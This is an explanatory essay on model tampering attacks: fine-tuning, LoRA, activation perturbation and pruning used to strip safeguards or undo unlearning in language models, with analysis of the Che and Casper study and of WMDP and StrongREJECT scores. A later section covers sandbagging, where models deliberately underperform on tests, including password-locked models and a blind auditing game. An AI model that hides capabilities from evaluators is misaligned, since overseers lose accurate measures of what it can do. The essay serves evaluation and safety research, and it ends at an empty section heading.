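# Model tampering attacks as an outside test of AI models, and their use as evidence for policy

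## What evaluators can change in a model, and why they do it

A model tampering attack is a change to the internals of an AI model, made to bring out behaviour that the model's developer tried to suppress. Some researchers call it a model manipulation attack. Evaluators use these attacks to weaken a model's safeguards and then measure what the model can do. The more common kind of test leaves the model unchanged and searches for prompts that produce harmful answers. This is called an input-space attack or, informally, a jailbreak. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments are writing evaluations of AI models into their frameworks for managing risk. The choice of test therefore affects policy as well as research.

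An evaluator with enough access to a language model can change its weights or its activations. The weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed from one prompt to the next. A large model has billions of them, and together they determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. As the model processes a prompt, each layer uses the weights to compute intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ with every prompt.

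Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. They then give it safety training, which uses examples of good conduct to teach it to refuse many harmful requests. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025), Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argues that this later training is shallow. In his account, models absorb harmful material along with everything else, and safety training teaches them to behave well on the surface while the capabilities stay latent.

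### Suppressed and absent capabilities

A model that refuses to answer and a model that cannot answer may look identical to someone typing questions. A capability is suppressed if the weights still hold what the answer needs and training has only made the answer unlikely to appear. It is absent if the model never learned the material or later training actually removed it. Someone can recover a suppressed capability by undoing the suppression, but they have to teach the model an absent one, which takes relevant data and usually much more training.

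No test cleanly separates uncovering knowledge a model already has from adding new knowledge. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) can do both, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concede in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that with enough data it can undo any model's safeguards. Evaluators therefore look at how little fine-tuning is needed. If a short run on loosely related text restores most of a model's score, the knowledge was probably there all along.

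Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge and leave the rest intact, and it is easy to misjudge whether it has worked. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from two models. Simple classifiers trained to identify the right answers from the models' activations then did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also ran an automated prompt attack on one of the models, using a single question from each field. The attack succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps but still produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. They concluded that their method did more than mask the knowledge. Che and colleagues later fine-tuned a different model that had undergone RMU, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats as another name for the same method, and the model regained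 much of its lost score.

### Who holds the weights, and who does the testing

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that allows the code and training data to stay private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service.

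A developer that hosts its own model can fix problems after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with it, which leaves only the protection in the weights, and tampering can change those.

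Developers do most of the testing of closed models themselves. Audits by third parties, organisations independent of the developer, depend on how much access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that outside auditors of leading closed models had so far worked mostly from prompts and outputs. Fine-tuning services, in which the developer trains a private copy of the model on a customer's data, fall somewhere in the middle of the levels of access the paper describes.

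| Access | What the evaluator can reach | What the evaluator can test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only (black-box) | Inputs and outputs | Question sets; prompt attacks, by hand or automated |
| Partial (grey-box) | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of candidate words | Prompt attacks that use this information |
| Fine-tuning service | Training on chosen data, on the developer's terms | Fine-tuning, within the limits of the service |
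| Full use without a copy (de facto white-box) | Any operation on the model, run indirectly | Tampering of every kind; study of internal mechanisms |
| Full access to weights (white-box) | The weights themselves | The same, with a copy in hand |

They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. It helps an auditor decide what to look for.

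*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats prompt-only testing as the minimum for an informative audit and credits it with three advantages: it works on any model whatever its inner design, it carries fewer of the risks that come with deeper access, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The last point is fair, because a tampered model is no longer the one that customers use.

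Outsiders hardly need permission to tamper with an open-weight model, since they can download the weights. Yet developers report little tampering of their own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found tampering tests for one, gpt-oss. They note that companies may have run tests they didn't report.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

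Suppose *h*(*x*) is the harmfulness of a model's response to prompt *x*. Let *X* be the set of all possible prompts and *S* the set an evaluator has tried. Because *S* is part of *X*,

max of *h* over *S* ≤ max of *h* over *X*.

Testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly it can behave. The worst behaviour found equals the worst possible only if the evaluator happened to try a worst-case prompt, and the evaluator can't tell from the test results whether that happened. More testing can raise the bound but never lower it, so a clean result is equally consistent with a safe model and a poor search. Evaluators also can't try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe, and many real prompts are much longer.

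An attacker with an open-weight model can choose a modification as well as a prompt. The worst case over both is at least as bad as the worst case over prompts alone, because the attacker can also leave the model unmodified. An evaluator who tampers with the model searches only part of this larger space, so the result is again a lower bound, but now on the worst case that is relevant for an open-weight model.

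With closed models, by contrast, the evaluator wants to know the worst that prompts can make the original model do, but tampering yields a score for an altered model. No theorem guarantees that this score is an upper bound on what prompts can elicit from the original. Che and colleagues justify the method partly by analogy with safety engineering, which tests critical systems under stresses at least as great as those they will meet in use. Builders, for example, design for several times the intended load. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because extra weight on a floor is more of the same force, while fine-tuning and prompting may act on a model through different mechanisms. Che and colleagues list this possibility among their method's limitations.

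### The families of tampering

**Full fine-tuning** can adjust every weight in the model. It gives the evaluator the most freedom and needs the most memory. The training data may be harmful or ordinary text. Ordinary text matters because a business that adapts a model to its own needs can weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

**Low-rank fine-tuning**, usually LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), gets much of the same effect at a fraction of the cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. A layer's weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers. LoRA leaves that matrix, *W*₀, alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

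*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number that the user picks. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and at rank 4 the file holding the correction shrank to 35 megabytes. They wanted to reduce the computing resources needed to adapt models, not to remove safeguards, but the saving is the same for either purpose.

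**Perturbing activations**, also called a latent-space attack, means adding something to the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs. This pushes the model towards an answer it would otherwise avoid, without changing its weights.

**Weight editing** changes chosen weights without further training. For instance, an evaluator who finds the component of a model linked to refusals can remove it and leave most of the model unchanged.

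**Pruning** sets to zero the weights that appear to contribute least. **Quantisation** stores each weight with less precision, much like rounding 0.4837 to 0.5. Evaluators test both because people routinely use them to make models smaller and faster, and safety training may depend on small differences between weights that rounding or deletion removes. Che and colleagues cite work showing that unlearning can be brittle under quantisation.

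Most research has focused on fine-tuning. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, nobody has yet seriously tried the other kinds of tampering against models built to resist it. They would also include some methods that fit none of these kinds, such as merging two models into one.

### Two reasons to tamper

The simpler reason to tamper with a model is to measure what a malicious user could do. If the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model, so an evaluator who does the same is testing the threat directly. This also applies to a closed model if its weights might leak or its developer offers a fine-tuning service. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which as few as ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a closed model.

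The other reason is to predict failures under prompts that nobody has found yet, which can make tampering informative even about a closed model that no customer will ever modify. A failure under fine-tuning is relevant to a product that doesn't offer fine-tuning only if models that fail easily under tampering also fail easily under new prompts. Che and colleagues report evidence that they often do. Fine-tuning may also expose a model that underperforms on purpose. A test run for one of these reasons doesn't automatically serve the other. For example, a result that establishes what an attacker could do with downloaded weights may be of little use in predicting how the chat service built on the same model will fail.

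### What the scores measure

WMDP-Bio, one of three benchmarks that recur in this research, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote its questions, which have four choices each, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions avoid the most dangerous material and cover its precursors, related topics and components. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they don't take a high score to show that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. They count 4,157 questions across biology, chemistry and computer security,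 while *Exploration Hacking* gives 3,668. The set has presumably changed between editions, so comparing scores from different papers requires some care.

StrongREJECT measures whether a model gives useful answers to forbidden requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 such requests in six categories, and a second language model grades each answer:

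score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. An answer rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing scores 0.5, and compliant nonsense scores close to zero. This matters a great deal for tampering, which can damage a model while removing its refusals. Cruder graders miss this damage. One that only searched for refusal phrases overrated answers by 0.48 on average compared with human judges, while StrongREJECT was off by about 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT still agreed consistently well with human labels, though a newer grader, JADES, did better.

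*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes MMLU, a test of general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Evaluators use it to see whether a change has damaged the model as a whole. When Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model's WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. This average concealed some harm, because the model did far worse on MMLU's virology questions.

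### Marginal and absolute risk

None of these scores measures risk. Absolute risk is all the harm a model could help cause, taking into account how likely it is. Marginal risk is the part a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools, such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues centred their framework for open models on marginal risk, and their survey of seven kinds of misuse found that past studies had mostly failed to assess this risk.

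The distinction affects how to interpret a tampering result. A new open-weight model might score 70% on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning. If an older model that anyone can download reaches 68% under the same treatment, the new release adds little danger on this measure. StrongREJECT is an extreme case because its designers chose requests that a person with internet access could answer in under an hour. A high score on it shows that the safeguards are gone, but is almost no evidence of added danger.

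If marginal risk is judged by comparing each release only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. A baseline set at release may also miss later changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new models with existing tools but warns that this doesn't establish how much harm a release could cause downstream, partly because later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections. It proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model.

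## The 2025 study that ran eleven attacks on 65 models

In one experiment, Che and colleagues tested tampering both as a measure of what attackers could do and as a predictor of failures under new prompts. They used five kinds of prompts and six kinds of tampering to attack 65 versions of a small language model, each of which had been through training meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Because all eleven attacks ran on the same models, the researchers could check whether models vulnerable to tampering are also vulnerable to prompts, and much of the case for tampering with closed models depends on the answer.

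### One model, 65 versions

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights. Meta had reported no tampering tests of its own before releasing Llama 2 or Llama 3. The researchers trained the model with each of eight unlearning methods, saving eight copies, called checkpoints, at even intervals during each method's training. This gave them 64 models at different stages of unlearning, which they released for others to study. The 65th was a public model that another team had trained with TAR, one of the eight methods.

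Two of the prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use calculations from inside the model to search for strings of text that raise its score. BEAST searches for strings that the model rates as likely. In PAIR, a second language model writes some text and then tries to improve it based on how well it worked. The researchers wrote the fifth prompt by hand. They also tried prompts packed with examples and translations into other languages, but left these out because both consistently failed.

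Two of the tampering attacks perturb activations, one where the model first turns words into numbers and the other a few layers later. A third prunes the model. The remaining three fine-tune it. One uses LoRA on general encyclopaedia text, which the paper calls benign fine-tuning. The other two train on biology papers, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning.

Every attack had to work on any question. This matters in a multiple-choice test because a prompt tuned to one question might force the model to print the right letter, which would not be evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge.

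Fine-tuning also took much less computation than searching for prompts. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model on a piece of text). By the paper's count, a fine-tuning attack needed at most 16, plus the same number of backward passes, which calculate how to adjust the weights. The texts varied in length, so these counts are only a rough guide to the computation used.

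### The unlearning score

A model that has lost its knowledge of hazardous biology is of little use if it has lost everything else too. Che and colleagues therefore gave each model a score that rewards the first loss and penalises the second:

score = [(WMDP before − WMDP after) − (utility before − utility after)] / (WMDP before − chance)

"WMDP" is accuracy on WMDP-Bio. "Utility" is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice, count for a quarter each, and MT-Bench, which uses longer written answers, counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses at random on hazardous biology but is otherwise unharmed scores 1.

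Representation rerouting (RR) did best. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a direction unrelated to the original one. WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Utility before unlearning was

0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525

and afterwards it was

0.25 × 0.61 + 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.6425.

The score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. The loss of utility is tiny partly by luck, because a three-point gain on AGIEval cancelled a three-point loss on MMLU.

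The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the checkpoint of each method with the highest unlearning score.

| Method | What the training does | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Raises the model's error on hazardous text relative to ordinary text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
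| RMU | Disrupts activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an adversary perturbs the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Teaches the model to imitate someone ignorant of the subject | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
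| TAR | Rehearses against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Alters activations to spoil hazardous answers and spare the rest | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The RR model scored at most 0.28 when tested with prompts, so someone who ran only those tests might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 0.66, recovering 40 of the 44 points the model had lost. The prompt tests alone would have badly misled anyone deciding whether the weights were safe to publish.

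The unlearning score is also misleading as a measure of safety. ELM scored 0.95, yet tampering restored all of its lost accuracy, while RMU scored 0.84 and resisted tampering better, at 0.57. The formula uses only the model's accuracy before any attack, so a method that hides knowledge well can score as high as one that deletes it.

### TAR's resistance and what it cost

TAR was the one method that largely withstood tampering. At each stage of training it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and adjusts the weights to make that attack fail. Its best checkpoint never got past 0.36. (The paper isn't entirely consistent here: this is a rise of 8 points, but the text says that one of nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy by more than 10.)

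However, the model could barely write. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, which lowered its utility to 0.2725, a loss of 0.38. The unlearning score is therefore (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09. Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for this reason. *TamperBench* (2026), a later suite of tampering tests, also found that TAR greatly reduced a model's general ability.

"Unremarkable" may be slightly too harsh. GradDiff did just as much damage to fluency, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and tampering still brought its model back to 0.67. Damage alone doesn't make a model resist fine-tuning, so TAR's training presumably contributed something more. Still, no developer would release a model in that state, and the experiment produced no model that was both useful and hard to tamper with.

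### How little training it took

A restored score is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge after unlearning only if little training was needed to restore it. Che and colleagues report undoing the unlearning in 16 training steps, each a single update of the weights based on a batch of examples. Every unlearning method that had preserved the model's general ability lost more than 30 points of its suppression.

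The most telling fine-tuning run took a single step on biology text that excluded hazardous material. It raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One update on such text could hardly have taught a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already, and unlearning had only made it hard to reach. This is the study's firmest result because it doesn't depend on any correlation between attacks.

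The figure of 16 steps doesn't match the appendix, where four of the nine listed fine-tuning runs lasted 25 or 50 steps. An earlier workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, put the limit at 50 steps of LoRA, so the longer runs may be left over from that version. This doesn't affect the single-step result, but some methods' largest losses may have taken more than 16 steps.

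### Whether different attacks find the same weakness

Tampering can predict how a model responds to prompts only if the two have something in common. To look for it, Che and colleagues made a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the eleven attacks, showing how much each attack raised each model's accuracy. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Then they applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that can approximately reproduce the whole table.

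Three such quantities were enough to explain 89% of the variation, whereas eleven unrelated attacks would need eleven. Casper takes this as evidence that the attacks exploit some of the same mechanisms inside the model.

Part of the result follows from the choice of attacks, though. The success rates of the five prompt attacks were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so five of the eleven columns contain little more information than one. Most of the tampering attacks were less strongly correlated, both with the prompt attacks and with each other. The component that explained the most variation separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks.

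Che and colleagues take the small number of components as a sign that attacks work through related mechanisms, and the weak correlations as a sign that tampering works through different mechanisms from prompting. These conclusions are in tension, though both can be partly true. The grid records only how well attacks worked, however, and two attacks can succeed on the same models for unrelated reasons. The researchers also looked for a physical sign of shallow unlearning. They expected robustness to go with a change in the rank of a model's activations (roughly, how many independent directions the activations vary in), but they report in the revised paper that it did not.

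### Predicting prompt attacks

The success of four tampering attacks correlated with the success of the prompt attacks. These four were pruning, benign fine-tuning, and the two attacks that perturb activations. In his 2025 talk, Casper suggested pruning as a stand-in for a prompt attack that the evaluator doesn't know about. In a harder test, the success of pruning and benign fine-tuning also correlated, though more weakly, with that of a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Only the team members affiliated with the institute could see that attack.

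These are the mildest attacks in the set, which may partly explain why they behave like prompts. A prompt can only influence a model weakly, so it succeeds when the suppression is fragile, and light damage to the weights may succeed in the same cases.

Evaluators will normally have run some prompt attacks already, and will want to know whether tampering adds anything. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that combined the results of several attacks to estimate the worst that any of six prompt attacks would achieve. To make the test realistic, they held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, so each regression was tested on a method that hadn't been used to fit it. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

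However, the comparison favours tampering. The lower figure comes from the best combination of prompt attacks, and the higher one from the best combination of any attacks. Since the second pool contains everything in the first, its best combination must be at least as good. With one of the six prompt attacks held out, there are 5 ways to pick four from the remaining five, and 330 ways once the six tampering attacks are added. Some of the improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from.

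The same problem affects a supporting result. The paper supports mixing attacks of different kinds by noting that each of the five best three-attack combinations included at least one tampering attack. But with six attacks of each kind, 200 of the 220 possible combinations do, so five combinations picked at random would all include one about 62% of the time.

Che and colleagues argue that their experiment, if anything, understates the value of tampering. The two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so an evaluator who lacked one still had a similar one. A new real-world attack may resemble nothing the evaluator has tried, and tampering might then add more. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The data support a modest gain from tampering in predicting the worst case, but show no consistent gain for the average prompt attack.

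### The claim of a conservative estimate

In the best-known result, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as the institute's private attack on 60. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of what prompts can bring out, meaning one that errs towards overstating the danger. Casper recommends such attacks to cautious evaluators even when the model is closed.

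A conservative estimate can still be of little use. Fine-tuning brought the RR model to 0.66, while the best prompt attack brought it only to 0.28. An evaluator who ran no attacks and assumed that unlearning had achieved nothing, so that every model still performed at the original's 0.70, would also have overestimated the best prompt attack for all eight methods in the table. A useful estimate has to distinguish models that prompts can break from models they can't, and the tampering estimate does this poorly for these eight. Tampering restored about as much in the RR model as in the RMU + LAT model (0.66 and 0.64), but prompts restored much more in the second (0.28 and 0.39).

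The count of 65 also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, and Che and colleagues say that their data points are not independent. If they were independent, one exception in 65 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the rule fails for fewer than about 7% of models. Counting each of the eight methods once gives eight successes out of eight, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Even the second calculation overstates the evidence, because all eight methods started from the same model and were not a random sample of the methods developers might use.

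The first row of the table is an exception. On the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 0.75, slightly higher than the best tampering attack at 0.71. Fine-tuning seems to have an advantage because it can undo suppression, so a good prompt may do as well or better when there is no suppression to undo.

Che and colleagues softened one claim before publishing the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They first wrote in the abstract that tests of inputs and outputs "cannot evaluate" realistic risks from open-weight models, then changed this to "cannot fully evaluate". They also renamed PB&J as K-FADE, but the headline numbers stayed the same. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because people who download a model can also prompt it, and the prompt attack gave the higher reading for the original Llama.

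### Models trained to refuse

Developers of commercial models rely mainly on refusals to block harmful requests, so it matters whether the pattern seen with unlearning also holds for refusal. Che and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight, including the original, were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with any request. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

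Attacks broke the safeguards of all the refusal-trained models. On eight of the nine models, fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was the uncensored model, perhaps because it had no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. That explanation would also fit the original Llama's biology scores.

The predictive result did not carry over to these nine models, where success at tampering had no clear correlation with success with the five prompt attacks. A real relationship could easily go undetected with so few models, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but that finding now lacks support in the setting closest to commercial practice. Three components explained 96% of the variation here, which is less impressive than it sounds because nine models can produce at most eight components.

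The researchers then used Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Tampering success did correlate with Cascade's success, but nine data points are too few to firmly establish either this correlation or the absence of the other correlation. More importantly, tampering did not tend to outperform Cascade. The conservative estimate therefore almost always held against published single-prompt attacks, held less often against the institute's private attack, and did not hold reliably against a strong multi-turn attack. An evaluator who relies on it assumes that future attacks will resemble the weaker ones tested here.

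The comparison with Cascade was somewhat uneven, because the tampered models were tested with only single prompts. An evaluator could fine-tune a model and then hold a conversation with it, which would probably elicit more from it than either method alone.

### From one exam to another

All the biology results so far depend on WMDP-Bio. To see whether they would transfer, Che and colleagues gave the unlearned models the UK AI Security Institute's test of biology that could be put to harmful use. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the other. Because this alone could make tampering look predictive, the researchers asked whether tampering results could predict the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio scores did not already account for. Mostly they could not, though pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

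The researchers conclude that tampering may show how a model will respond to a different attack without showing how it will do at a different task. This seriously limits its use as evidence for policy. An evaluator who finds that fine-tuning restores a model's WMDP-Bio score knows that suppression failed on that benchmark, but would need to test the tampered model on more realistic tasks to learn how dangerous it is.

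### What a closed model's developer could do with such a test

Casper would base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) on this research. If fine-tuning brings out harmful capabilities at least as well as any other method, and a model withstands a short course of fine-tuning, then prompts should also fail to bring out those capabilities. He believes this argument could support releasing a closed model. For open-weight models, he claims only that it would probably be no worse than the existing alternatives.

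The reasoning is sound if the first premise holds, and the study supports it for many single-prompt attacks on one family of models. Cascade is the clearest reason for doubt. Another problem is that hardly any useful model passes. Casper himself put the best resistance available in spring 2025 at a few dozen fine-tuning examples. As long as nearly every model fails, a failure doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular chat service is safe to run. The RR model failed too, even though prompts got almost nothing out of it. A pass would be much more informative, if someone could make a model pass without ruining it the way TAR did.

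Che and colleagues tested only versions of one eight-billion-weight model and warn that other models may behave differently. Larger models might store knowledge in ways that make it easier or harder to suppress, and developers combine refusals, filtered training data and other measures that the study looked at separately or not at all. *TamperBench* has since run tampering attacks on 21 models and found that they readily produce harmful answers after tampering, which adds to the evidence that safeguards are easy to remove. Repeating the predictive part of the study on a larger model would be harder, because it would require many versions of that model with different degrees of suppression, and strong prompt attacks that the people doing the tampering haven't seen. Training those versions separately would help, because 65 models would then be closer to 65 independent pieces of evidence.

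## Fine-tuning models that hide a capability

The unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested did badly on biology questions no matter who was asking. Evaluators have a harder time with a model that does badly only when someone is testing it. Researchers call this sandbagging. The model hides a capability it still has, so the test understates the harm it could do.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe several ways a model could come to hide a capability. A dishonest developer could train it to fail tests of dangerous capabilities. Shallow unlearning could have a similar effect by accident. A model might also recognise an evaluation and strategically underperform, although the researchers thought in late 2025 that basic monitoring would probably catch any model of the time that tried.

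More prompting may not reveal a hidden capability, because a sandbagging model can answer every new prompt with the same plausible mistakes. Fine-tuning is more likely to work, because if the skill is still in the weights, training on a few correct answers may be enough to make the model use it.

### Password-locked models

It is hard to tell whether a method for exposing sandbagging works, because nobody knows what a suspect model can really do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got round this by building models with a hidden skill they could measure. A password-locked model answers well when the prompt contains a particular string, the password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The training data for the lock pools two sets of examples:

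*D* = {(*x*, weak answer to *x*)} ∪ {(*p* + *x* + *p*, strong answer to *x*)}

Here *x* is a question and *p* is the password, which appears before and after the question. If the model scores 30% without the password and 80% with it, it is hiding 50 percentage points. The higher score also shows that the model hasn't lost the skill. Researchers can then try to raise the score without the password and see how much of the gap they close.

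### How few examples it took

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering MMLU questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers. On the tasks with longer answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Putting correct examples in the prompt sometimes failed to recover performance on MMLU, where the locking process had trained the model to ignore them.

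The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, no matter how many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a real evaluation, in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. That test may have understated what Claude 3 could do.

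They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but doesn't need the answers in advance. The model proposes solutions, and training reinforces the good ones. This recovered most of the hidden skill at coding and at explaining errors if the locked model's answers were already decent. In maths, a model locked to imitate a very weak one produced too few correct solutions for training to reinforce.

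Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove by fine-tuning. To check, the researchers built small models that were locked from the start of training. Fine-tuning unlocked these too, but it needed two to four times as many examples. The models had only 18 million weights and worked on a toy task, so this is modest reassurance. Hofstätter and colleagues later made tougher locks for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning still worked on these, but steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction, did not.

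### The auditing game

In those experiments the researchers knew which models had locks. Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a blind test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on what.

Two models that hid a capability, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a Llama model with eight billion weights across a wide range of tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that involved software tools. Its password was a tool description indented with two spaces instead of the usual four, and Oak did better when it was given one.

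The red team made the three models that were not hiding a capability look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was the eight-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that performed like a small one.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. It read transcripts, tried sixteen system prompts and checked activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and declared Cedar, which was hiding a capability, the only one fit to deploy. These errors came largely from relying on prompting, which improved Cedar less than Yew, and even unrelated text sometimes raised an honest model's score. The activations did point to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them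 enough to act on them.

The team then had another 80 person-hours, this time with the option to fine-tune the models. For each task it tried, it trained the model on one correct answer from a stronger model. Its confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, and it cleared Maple. But it also cleared Oak, which it had rightly suspected before, and still suspected Baobab and Yew, two of the three honest models. It therefore judged two of the five models correctly.

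That result understates how well fine-tuning can work. The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises or train Yew on anything. When the researchers later trained Oak on one such exercise, its score rose by 36 points, which they believe would have exposed it, though by then they knew which model to look at. The red team's tricks also partly explain the wrong flags, since the blue team flagged none of the three honest models in an easier trial game where those models were unmodified. The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a general error rate.

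The table shows some scores, in per cent, before and after training on a single correct answer.

| Model | Task | Sandbagging? | Before | With password | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Reasoning | Yes | 75 | 90 | 92 |
| Original Llama 70B | Reasoning | No | 89 | – | 91 |
| Llama 8B | Reasoning | No | 61 | – | 71 |
| Oak | Hacking exercises | Yes | 28 | 41 | 64 |
| Original Llama 70B | Hacking exercises | No | 57 | – | 63 |
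| Baobab | Science questions | No | 55 | – | 65 |
| Baobab | Tic-tac-toe | No | 28 | – | 98 |
| Llama 8B | Tic-tac-toe | No | 97 | – | 100 |

Not every kind of fine-tuning worked. The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which almost eliminated refusals but lowered scores on most tasks. Earlier researchers had succeeded with this method, using training data closer to the tests. Evaluators therefore can't assume that removing a model's refusals reveals its full capabilities.

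### Uncovered or taught

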